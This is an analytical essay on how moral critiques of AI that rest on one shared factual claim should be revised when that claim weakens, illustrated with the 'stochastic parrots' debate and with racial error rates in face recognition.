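# What happens to AI ethics and safety arguments when a shared factual premise weakens

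## How several concerns come to rest on one factual claim

Critics of a technology often support several moral concerns, or seem to, with one factual claim about what the technology does. Many critiques of artificial intelligence take this form, because a claim about what a system can or cannot do may bear on fairness, privacy, work and safety at once. Such claims can also go out of date quickly. When one weakens, some of the concerns should be dropped, some need new support and some are unaffected, and it takes work to tell which are which.

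Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor that answers questions and marks homework. A parent complains to the head teacher that the tutor gets one answer in five wrong and is therefore unfair to pupils, intrusive and bad for teachers. A year later, the company replaces the underlying model, and the tutor now makes fewer mistakes than the staff. The head teacher replies that the complaint is out of date.

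The head is partly right. The tutor was unfair because its mistakes did most harm to pupils with nobody at home to catch them, and that harm has stopped. But the tutor is still intrusive, because the company still stores everything the pupils type. Teachers no longer spend their evenings correcting the tutor's errors, but the school cut two teaching posts when it bought the tutor, and a better tutor makes further cuts more likely.

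The parent's letter is a *bundled critique*, meaning that it presents several moral concerns as if they all rested on one factual claim. The claim that the tutor is inaccurate is the *shared premise*. Unfairness is a *dependent concern*, which loses its support if the shared premise is false. Intrusion is an *independent concern*, whose support does not use the shared premise. The harm to teachers is *partly dependent*, since only some of its support comes from the shared premise. *Unbundling* the letter would mean stating each concern with its own premises, so that the parent and the head could test, keep or drop each one separately.

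Unbundling the concerns also brings out their moral premises. A parent who argues from an error rate of one in five to "the school should not use this tutor" needs a moral premise as well, for instance that a school should not hand out help whose faults fall hardest on the pupils with the least support. Philosophers usually trace the point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone to David Hume. Critics often leave the moral premise out because it seems too obvious to write down. Once they include it, the concerns are easier to tell apart, since objections about unfairness and intrusion rest on different moral premises, which require different facts.

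A *contingent objection* is one that better technology or new data could answer, while an *in-principle objection* would stand even if the technology worked perfectly. This distinction differs from the one between dependent and independent concerns, because an independent concern can be of either kind. The complaint about stored typing is independent of the tutor's accuracy but contingent, because the company could build a tutor that stores nothing. A parent who believed that children should learn from people who know them would have an in-principle objection, which no improvement to the tutor could answer.

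### Linked, convergent and divergent support

Argumentation theorists call reasons *linked* when they support a conclusion only jointly, as the factual and moral premises about unfairness do, and *convergent* when each supports the conclusion separately. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, illustrates convergence with three reasons against capital punishment: it breaches human rights codes, it cannot be undone when a court has made a mistake, and it is not needed to stop a murderer from killing again. If one of those reasons failed, a reader could still weigh the others.

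*Divergent* support runs the other way, from one premise to several conclusions. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, trace the term to a 1950 textbook by Monroe Beardsley, who applied it to arguments in which "the same reason supports several conclusions". A bundled critique looks divergent, but it also has linked and convergent parts. Each concern needs a moral premise linked to its factual one, and some concerns have convergent support of their own that the critic may not have spelled out. How much losing the shared premise weakens a concern depends on that further support.

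Sometimes an argument is just as strong without one of its premises. Hitchcock gives an example in which two premises already prove that there is no life on Mars, and a third is that Mars is an asteroid. The third premise is false, but the proof doesn't need it. Similarly, the parent's complaint about intrusion did not depend on inaccuracy, though the word "therefore" wrongly suggested that the two were connected.

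Real arguments are harder to sort into these types than the definitions suggest. Yu and Zenker object that the usual tests depend on how an argument's strength would change if a premise changed, so analysts have to evaluate an argument to find its structure, when they were meant to find the structure first. Yu (2025) proposes a different test in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*. Hitchcock thinks some arguments may have no correct classification, and recommends evaluating them without classifying them. That advice suits the problem of the shared premise well enough. The analyst needs to work out how much support each concern has left without the premise, and can do that without deciding whether the parent's letter as a whole is linked or convergent.

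### False premises, unsupported premises and bad arguments

A premise can weaken in different ways. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes two kinds of *defeater*, a consideration that defeats a reason for believing something. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason only to doubt that the evidence supports the belief. For example, an object looking red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason but does not show that the object is some other colour.

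Suppose the parent took the figure of one in five from a test of 200 questions. A larger test on which the same tutor got nearly everything right would rebut the claim. If the answer key to the first test turned out to be full of mistakes, that would only undercut the claim, leaving the parent with no reason to call the tutor inaccurate and the head with no reason to call it accurate. The sensible response would then be to run another test, although people could easily call the claim "debunked" in either case. McGrath adds in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat includes cases where a justification loses only some of its force. Neither kind of defeat occurred in the original story, where the claim was true when the parent made it and the company later changed the tutor.

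A conclusion can still be true when a premise offered for it is plainly false. The *argument from fallacy* is the mistake of inferring that a claim is false because someone has argued badly for it. The Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* covers arguments with false premises as well as those with faulty reasoning, and allows an exception where there is a presumption on one side, as in a trial. If the prosecution's case fails, the court acquits without finding that the accused is innocent. A school that permits any tool nobody has shown to be harmful grants the tutor a similar presumption. Under that rule, refuting the parent's argument settles what the school will do, but not whether the tutor harms anyone. If the school instead required proof of harmlessness first, the refutation would settle neither question.

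Pollock's method for working out which conclusions a reasoner may accept guards against the mistake by recording each argument separately, even when two arguments share a conclusion. If one argument fails, the other can still support the conclusion.

### Giving up a belief that has lost its support

The remaining question is what the parent should believe once the support is gone. Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) contrasts two accounts of rational belief revision. On the *foundations theory*, a person gives up a belief that has lost its justification. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) says more exactly that a belief survives the loss of one justification as long as an independent one remains, and is given up when none does. On the *coherence theory*, which Harman preferred, a person may continue to believe something "in the absence of a special reason not to"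 (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*). Harman's argument is largely that people forget why they came to hold most of their beliefs, so the foundations theory would have them abandon nearly all of those beliefs.

The two accounts are closer than they appear in the parent's case, where one seems to require withdrawing the charge of unfairness now and the other keeping it until someone shows that the tutor is fair. As Feldman (1989) pointed out in a review of the book, under Harman's coherence theory, people should also abandon a belief once they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. The dispute has centred on experiments in which people learn that the evidence for a belief was unreliable and tend to go on believing anyway. On Harman's approach this looks rational, because people no longer recall that the belief came from the discredited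 evidence. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, replies that these people have received the kind of positive reason for doubt that the coherence theory itself recognises, so continuing to believe is irrational on either account. If Godden is right, Harman's theory does not justify a critic in keeping a concern while knowing that its premise has failed and that it had no other support.

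The accounts disagree about beliefs whose original reasons have been forgotten. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends keeping a belief after the evidence that once supported it has deteriorated. Feldman takes a middle position, that a person who has lost the original justification often has a new one. He could not remember first learning that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs of this kind were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected this one. A belief that it will be sunny for next Sunday's picnic is unjustified if no forecast or similar track record supports it.

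Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, objects that keeping track of reasons is hard for people in practice but not hard in principle. A computer can do it by following the links from a deleted belief to whatever that belief supported, then deleting anything without independent support. Articles and open letters help people do the same, because they record reasons alongside conclusions. Someone who has published a critique can therefore seldom claim to have forgotten the reasons for it. This makes the foundations rule the fairer standard for public argument, while Harman's leniency suits concerns whose origin nobody can now trace.

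### What a weaker premise does to each concern

Some invented numbers show how far apart the concerns can move. Suppose a reader's *credence* (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in the shared premise falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose also that the premise, if true, establishes a given concern with probability 0.7, which covers everything else the argument needs, including the moral premise. If the concern has no other support, its probability falls from 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

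A second reason might establish the concern with probability 0.4 whether or not the shared premise is true. If the two reasons are independent, the concern lacks support only when both fail. Its support then falls from 1 − (0.44 × 0.6), or about 0.74, to 1 − (0.86 × 0.6), or about 0.48. Support for a concern that rests only on the second reason stays at 0.4.

| What supports the concern | Shared premise at 0.8 | Shared premise at 0.2 |
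|---|---|---|
| The shared premise only | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| The shared premise and a second, independent reason | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The second reason only | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These figures give the probability that at least one of the stated reasons succeeds, not the probability that the concern is true, since it might be true for a reason nobody has offered. Reading 0.14 as "probably false" would therefore repeat the argument from fallacy. The drop to 0.2 also assumes that somebody has rebutted the premise. An undercutting defeater would only discredit the evidence for the premise, so the reader would return to the credence they held before that evidence. If that was 0.5, the concern with no other support would fall to 0.35 rather than 0.14.

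Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the second reason is that teachers distrust the tutor because of its errors. If this reason establishes the concern with probability 0.5 when the tutor is inaccurate and never otherwise, it initially looks as strong as an independent reason with probability 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). The probability of the concern then starts at 0.68 and falls to 0.17, only slightly higher than it would be without the second reason. Safety engineers also like to support one claim with several arguments, and they have to look out for the same hidden dependence.

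Philosophers disagree about whether independent reasons add up. Hitchcock reports that Pollock doubted it and took a conclusion to be only as well supported as its strongest single argument. On that view the concern with two reasons goes from 0.56 to 0.40. Hitchcock contrasts this with Marcello Selinger's rule, which lets reasons accumulate by the formula 2*x* + 2*y* − 2*xy* − 1, where *x* and *y* are the degrees of acceptability that two arguments confer. This is the calculation above on a scale where ½ rather than 0 means no support. Hitchcock regards the disagreement as an unresolved clash of intuitions. It makes little difference here, because on either rule the dependent concern collapses, the independent one stays where it was, and the partly dependent one keeps at least the support its second reason gives it.

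### Two errors, and how to judge a case

A concern is *dropped without cause* if people give it up after a premise weakens, even though it has other adequate support. The head who throws away the whole letter makes this mistake about the stored typing, and so does a parent who is too embarrassed to mention the typing again. A concern is *kept without cause* if its only support has weakened and its advocates keep asserting it with no new argument. A parent who still calls the tutor unfair, and gives no further reason, makes this mistake. But a parent who now says the tutor is unfair because it needs a fast connection at home has offered a new argument, which the head must judge on its merits.

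How much support a critic needs depends on what the critic is asking for. Support of 0.4 is enough to ask the school to look into whether the tutor harms pupils, but too little to state as fact that it does.

The following seven disputes come from AI ethics and AI safety. In each, critics raised, or seemed to raise, several concerns based on one prominent factual claim, which later evidence or later systems called into question, sometimes only in part. These are well-known disputes rather than a random sample. A critic who quietly withdrew one point and kept the rest would probably have left no dispute to study, so these cases cannot show how common either error is. Some also differ from a letter from one parent, because groups have their own motives for presenting claims together.

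The same questions apply to every concern. What reason did the critics give at the time, and does that reason still support the concern without the shared premise? What happened to the concern afterwards, and did the remaining support justify that outcome?

Hindsight can distort the answers. Anyone who knows that a premise failed will be tempted to think it was always shaky, and to blame critics for trusting the best evidence of their day. The parent, for instance, was right about the first tutor. Sympathy with the critics can also distort the answers, because a friendly reader may find in an old text an independent argument that its authors never made. Hitchcock recommends moderate charity towards ambiguous texts, which means choosing the reading that makes them more plausible, and in these cases that reading will tend to include independent support. Attention to dates helps with both problems.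 A reader should work out the structure of a critique from what its authors published before the premise weakened, count any later reformulation as a new argument, and use the evidence of the time to judge whether their confidence in the premise was reasonable. Some difficulty remains, because whoever picks out the critics' main reason from an old text already knows what happened next.

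## Language models as "stochastic parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned fellow researchers against building ever larger *language models*, systems that learn to predict words from the words around them. Its concerns were pollution, financial cost, prejudice, wasted research and the risk that readers would be fooled. Most people who know the phrase "stochastic parrot" know it as a verdict on what language models can do, which is narrower than the paper's purpose. The title made all the paper's concerns seem to rest on a shared factual premise, that a language model does not understand the text it produces. By late 2026 models were proving famous conjectures in mathematics, and on some readings of "understand" the premise had become very hard to defend.

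### The concerns in the 2021 paper

Most of the paper relates to the size of language models, as its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", suggests. In 2019 Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

Bender and colleagues start with the environmental harm and financial cost of this growth. Their carbon figures came from an earlier study that other researchers later corrected, but their moral point was about who bears the harm. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and its people suffer from the emissions of English-language models while nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi, their language. The expense also shuts poorer institutions out of research. By one estimate, raising a translation system's score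 by 0.1 points on the standard BLEU scale cost about $150,000 in computing.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" turns next to the training data. Even a huge collection of web pages can be unrepresentative, because some people write far more of the web than others. OpenAI collected the data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the sample less representative. The makers of one popular dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography and some hate speech but also pages where LGBTQ people wrote about their own lives. Models that learn from such data pick up its prejudices. BERT, for example, associated mentions of disability with negative words. A fixed dataset also preserves old attitudes after a social movement has changed them, a risk the paper calls "value-lock".

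Nobody can check for such problems without knowing what the data contains. Bender and colleagues say a developer has *documentation debt* when their dataset is undocumented and already too large to document. They recommend budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much data as that budget covers.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also questioned whether researchers had been "led down the garden path", since their great efforts to raise language models' scores on tests of language understanding might bring the field no closer to machines that understand. It also argued that people who read fluent text automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions, and use that imagined writer to make sense of the words. When a model wrote the text, the reader supplies all of the meaning. Extremists could exploit this habit by filling a message board with posts from invented sympathisers.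 Fluent mistakes are also dangerous. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gives its famous definition only in the part about readers, after the sections on cost, training data and research. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. The system follows probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (*stochastic* means involving chance). Soon afterwards, the paper separates one concern from the rest. Attackers can get a large model to repeat personal details from its training data, a risk that "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence".

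### From form to meaning

The argument behind the premise appeared a year earlier, in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (2020). They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation *M* consisting of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that *e* can evoke. To *understand* is to recover *i* from *e*. For example, a listener who understands "Open the window!" works out that the speaker wants the window open.

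A language model's training data contains many linguistic expressions but none of the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form "cannot in principle" learn meaning. More text would not help, because it would only add more expressions.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks, and A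 asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a stick is.

The octopus story supports two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the octopus does not understand, whatever it writes, because it never had access to A's intents. This follows from the definitions, so no test result could refute it. The second is a prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually fail at something. Bender and Koller make both claims. They write that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and in an appendix they judge that completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model. But they also allow that if software trained only on form learned to translate accurately, this might just show that translation does not require understanding. On that reasoning, the prediction could fail without counting against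 the definition.

Their argument covers systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some meaning if its data also includes photographs, or exercises in which people have marked how one sentence relates to another. They make a similar concession about computer code that comes with tests of what it should do.

Bender and colleagues were less careful a year later, when they wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models tackle tests of understanding, even though developers had often given those models extra training on the tasks. Their evidence came from experiments on the tests. In one that Bender and Koller describe, BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments, but its score fell to chance when the experimenters added negated versions of the questions so that particular words no longer predicted the answers. This was an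 undercutting defeater for the belief that BERT understood arguments, because it gave good reason to distrust the original score. It left open what a later model might do.

### Which concerns use the premise

A simple way to sort the concerns is to ask which would remain if a model understood everything it wrote, by whatever definition of understanding the reader prefers.

| Concern | Reason given in 2021 | Relation to the premise |
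|---|---|---|
| Environmental and financial cost | Large models use a lot of energy and money, and the people harmed gain least | Independent |
| Undocumented data | Nobody can inspect or answer for a dataset that nobody has described | Independent |
| Bias | Models repeat the prejudices in web text | Independent |
| Leaked personal details | Large models memorise some of their training data | Independent |
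| Diverted research | Rising scores bring no progress towards understanding, and other methods and languages lose out | Partly dependent |
| Misled readers | People take fluent text for the words of someone who means it and will answer for it | Partly dependent |

Some concerns clearly do not depend on whether language models understand language. A model that understood language would still use electricity. People understand language and still hold stereotypes, so understanding would not cure bias.

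The complaint about diverted research depends only partly on the premise that language models don't understand language. Bender and colleagues regretted that work on large models took time away from methods that capture meaning. This part needs the premise, since the work would count as progress if those models were learning to understand. They also regretted that it took time away from small, carefully chosen datasets in more languages. More than 90% of the world's languages, used by over a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. A laboratory that works only on English doesn't help those people, whether or not its model understands anything. Finally, they repeated a warning from the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones that researchers who treat language models as a convenient technology may give up on explaining language. This part doesn't need the premise either,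 because a model could understand language, as human brains do, without showing researchers how language works.

The concern about readers also combines three possible mistakes. A reader may believe a text because it is fluent. The harm from this depends on how often the model is wrong, so it should shrink as models improve. A reader may also credit the machine with a mind, which is a mistake only if the machine has none, so this part of the concern depends directly on the premise. Or the reader may assume that someone is accountable for the text. Bender and colleagues emphasise this mistake most, writing that the risks of synthetic text are "deeply connected" to the lack of any accountable person or organisation. That lack could remain even if the machine understood every word. The concern about propaganda doesn't depend on the premise either, and understanding would make the problem worse,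 because a model that understood an extremist group's targets would be more useful to its recruiters.

### What weakened the premise

Some of the evidence comes from *interpretability* research, which studies what happens inside a model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it the board or the rules. The researchers could still tell from the model's internal activity which squares held which colour of piece, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal there. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers substituted a representation of California, it answered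 "Sacramento".

These results are strong evidence against describing language models as "haphazardly stitching" text together. The Othello model is an especially good test because, like the octopus, it had only form to learn from, yet it learned something about the situation that produced the form. Bender and Koller had already argued that a network's internal representations are neither conventional meanings nor communicative intents, which is correct by their definition of meaning. But that argument doesn't support the "haphazardly stitching" description, because a model that keeps track of the board is doing more than reproducing familiar sequences of moves.

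The prediction about what models could do failed sooner. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers in the year that Bender and Koller's paper came out. By November 2026 the examples were far more impressive. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day. VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture from the late 1970s about the *permanent*, a quantity computed from an *n* by *n* grid of numbers. The conjecture is that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any power of *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. This eventually exceeds every power of *n*, because *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*). OpenAI's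 proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis a few days earlier. The proof was 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Aaronson's title was ironic, but people on social media scolded him for insulting the machines, so he later added a note.

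Nobody had proved these conjectures before, so the models cannot have copied the proofs from their training data. That rules out the octopus's method of finding a similar message and repeating the old reply. But mathematics is an easier test in one respect, because the correctness of a formal proof depends only on its symbols, and checking it requires no experience of physical objects. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about reasoning but much weaker evidence about whether a model can connect words to physical things.

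Training has changed too. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 before any further training. Asked "who was the president in 1880", it followed the question with invented history, because it had learned to continue text, not to answer questions. Developers now train models to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers, and many models also learn from images or from running code. A reader objected that these systems still produce one likely word after another. That describes how they produce output, but Bender and Koller's argument was about what the training data lacks, and by their own account images and tests of code supply some of it. The original argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to today's systems, just as the complaint about the school's AI tutor stopped being fair once the company replaced the model.

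The evidence bears on some meanings of "understanding" but not others. If the word means having internal representations of a subject, or being able to reason about it in new cases, current models have a good deal of it. If it means linking words to things in the world, the evidence is more mixed and depends on the system. The evidence does not address the sense that Bender seems to care about most. Asked whether people are parrots too, she told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people reuse phrases because the phrases are meaningful to them, and "with communicative intent". No proof or test score can show that a model means what it writes in that sense, or that it is conscious.

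### Diverted research and misled readers since then

Bender and colleagues argued that large language models were diverting research effort, and doubted that work on them was bringing general language understanding any closer. Events have gone against them on this point, because the systems that now prove theorems are descendants of those models. A critic can still defend the complaint by insisting that understanding requires communicative intent, but must then explain why researchers should pursue that kind of understanding, when Bender and Koller themselves accept that even accurate translation may not need it. There is no longer good reason to make this part of the complaint in its 2021 form. A more modest version, that some other method would have achieved as much with fewer resources, is hard to assess because nobody ran the experiment. The complaint about neglected languages never depended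 on the premise, but it now needs up-to-date figures.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" should be judged partly by the evidence available in 2021. Researchers had good experimental evidence that models were passing tests by exploiting accidental clues, so it was reasonable to ask whether the field was on the wrong path. But the paper's flat statement that no understanding was taking place went further than those experiments could support.

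In the argument about misled readers, the claim about accuracy has weakened most. Bender said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). This is defensible for a model that has only learned to continue text, because its training rewarded likely words and truth was a by-product. It is wrong about a model whose developers rewarded it for being right, since 17 million lines could not pass a proof checker by luck.

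Improvement may create a different problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, argues that people will use models for unsuitable tasks because the models seem more reliable, and that errors in long chains of automated work can accumulate unnoticed until something fails. This argument is new, since the 2021 worry was about text that was fluent and often wrong. It is plausible, but Salvaggio offers no measurements. The argument about accountability has not weakened, because a person wrongly denied a benefit by an automated system needs somebody to appeal to, however capable the system is.

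### The dispute of 2026

The argument over the phrase has been partly about who misled whom. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans accuses left-wing writers of treating "it only predicts the next word" as settling what AI can do. He quotes versions of the line from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*, and traces it to Bender. Citing the words "in principle" in her paper with Koller, he argues that she was offering a philosophical definition, which improvements in the technology could not affect. He thinks her readers mistook it for a finding about capability and so felt free to ignore the technology.

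The diagnosis is good, but it is too easy on Bender. The appendix about three plus five and the Magic 8 ball comparison were both claims about capability. Readers who concluded that the models could not do much had understood at least some of her message.

Kagan-Kans also noticed an inconsistency in how critics talk about jobs. They believe that employers want to replace workers with AI, but also that AI cannot do the work. Salvaggio, who wrote partly in reply to him, agrees. Systems that don't work "would pose no threat to labor", he writes, and critics who expect the industry to collapse because its products are useless need only wait. He wants critics to argue instead about surveillance, the industry's political power, the taking of data, racism and misogyny in the models, and who bears the costs.

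In a later essay, Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio goes further, claiming that expert critiques of language models never depended on the models being useless. He is right about most of the 2021 paper, as the table above shows, but wrong about the part on diverted research, which did depend on what the models could achieve. The essay also says that Bender objected to the opening words of his defence of her work, "AI technology is advancing", and asked what he thought the models could do that she and her co-authors denied. Critics who agree about bias and accountability can still disagree sharply about the premise, and these critics hadn't noticed their disagreement because they used the same phrase.

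Salvaggio had by then decided to stop using the parrot image for systems that carry out tasks on their own. He had defended it to a room of AI designers in San Francisco and come to think that people who hear "stochastic parrots" often stop listening. Bender suspected that misogyny explained part of the hostility to the metaphor, which women had coined, and Salvaggio agreed. Whatever the reason, people who stop listening at the metaphor don't hear the concerns about training data. This is one man's impression, but it clearly shows how a doubtful premise can keep people from hearing a concern that doesn't depend on it.

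Margaret Mitchell, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, published a post in March 2026 titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". She distinguishes the language models the paper discussed from the larger AI systems that companies now build around them. She also explains the phrase as a warning against inferring that a machine is intelligent because it produces fluent language. The warning is sound, and the 2021 paper already included it in the passage about readers who imagine a writer. But it only shows that fluency is poor evidence of intelligence, and someone impressed by a proof of VP ≠ VNP is relying on different evidence.

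The AI policy researcher David Manheim splits the phrase "stochastic parrots" into seven claims. He considers it refuted that a language model is just a table of which words tend to follow which. He thinks the same of the claim that a model cannot revise its beliefs because its parameters are fixed, since GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. He finds two other claims badly weakened, that models lack the internal operations that make up reasoning and that their apparent skill is a brittle by-product of training that will break down in unfamiliar conditions. The claim that models have no goals of their own is also badly weakened, unless its defenders refuse to count any goal as genuine. No evidence could refute the claim that models lack consciousness or a soul, but it has little to do with the parrot argument. Manheim thinks the last claim, that reasoning is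 a social practice in which speakers answer for what they assert, survives as a point about the standing that society gives to machines, not about their abilities.

Manheim's list of seven claims has faults. Bender and colleagues did not think that language models were simple word tables, and they explain how newer models differ from the older ones that were. The list also has no separate entry for reference to the outside world, which is the point of the octopus story. But it does explain why the argument went in circles. People who say "stochastic parrot" can mean very different things, which Manheim calls a "conflationary alliance", a term he borrows from Andrew Critch. A critic who loses on one meaning can then move to another without noticing. The list also helps show which claims each moral concern depends on. The complaint about diverted research depends on the claims about reasoning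 and brittleness, which are weak. The complaint about accountability depends only on the social claim, and the complaint about bias depends on none of the seven.

Bender replied in May 2026 that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that refuting the phrase refutes the paper. But a description can be false, and this one includes the words "without any reference to meaning". It can also serve as a premise, as it did in the 2021 paper, which concluded that the sense readers find in synthetic text is an illusion. Bender's 2026 encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents a very similar idea as "an alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason. The hypothesis is that they model the distribution of words and that the people testing them mistake this for reasoning. This can be tested, and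 the evidence from late 2026 is mostly against it.

Some critics have accepted the correction without giving up their politics. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, largely agrees with Kagan-Kans and urges progressives to get their facts right so that they can shape the debate. The Argument calls for people to stop using the phrase, and adds that conceding the point does not require becoming an AI booster.

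### Bias and training data

If the collapse of the premise had weakened the concerns that don't depend on it, the effect should be visible in how people now handle bias and undocumented data.

In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models trained to avoid prejudice. The models did well when asked openly about stereotypes, but when asked to match words with social groups, they still linked race with crime and men with science, and their advice reflected these associations. This supports a warning from 2021 that auditors find only the kinds of bias they think to look for. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the result cannot show how biased the models of late 2026 are. It does show that bias persisted even as models became far more capable than those of 2021. Bias is a contingent objection because better training might one day answer it. Critics such as Salvaggio are justified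 in continuing to raise it, provided that they keep testing new models.

No leading developer adopted the rule of collecting only as much data as it could document. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the things companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and a different mix of companies, but the scores show no improvement.

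Developers never took up this concern, and they have reasons for secrecy unrelated to whether models understand language, such as competition and copyright lawsuits. Lawmakers, meanwhile, have begun to require some disclosure. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. A California law has required developers of generative AI to post information about their training data since January 2026. Neither law depends on whether the models understand anything, and they require much less than Bender and colleagues called for. The European summary must name the main sources of data, including the websites that contributed most, but readers will not learn from it whose writing the filters removed.

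## Face recognition, racial bias and surveillance

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, had earlier helped start an argument about software that analyses faces. Critics said that face recognition made more mistakes about women and people with dark skin, and many of them wanted governments to stop using it. They also objected that it invades privacy, frightens people away from protests and gives the police too much power. In public debate, the claim about mistakes became the shared premise, although several of these objections do not depend on it. Part of that premise has since weakened, because the best systems now make very few mistakes with good photographs. However, they still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and police often have only bad photographs.

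### Matching and its errors

A face recognition program converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the one for another photograph, and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen *threshold*, the program reports a match.

In *one-to-one* matching, the program compares a person with a single photograph, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. In *one-to-many* matching, it compares a photograph with a *gallery*, such as a police force's mugshots. Live facial recognition is one-to-many matching in the street, where a camera scans every passing face and the program compares each one with a watchlist.

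A *false positive* is a match between photographs of two different people, and a *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. A higher match threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, but a false positive in a criminal investigation can lead police to the wrong person.

False matches become more likely as the gallery of photos grows. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and police search 1.6 million mugshots for somebody who is not among them. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,600,000, or about 80%. One-to-many programs therefore need a stricter threshold or some other correction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the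 Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the best program in one official test made a false match in only about one search in 300 against a gallery of that size.

### Evidence of unequal errors

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They suspected that the usual test photographs hid some failures, since about 80% of the people in one popular collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. They put together a more balanced set, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final judgement of each person's skin type. These were the programs' error rates:

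| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time overall but wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five, which a customer who saw only the overall figure would not have guessed. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. They looked at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin. In these portraits, Microsoft's program made mistakes only about darker-skinned women.

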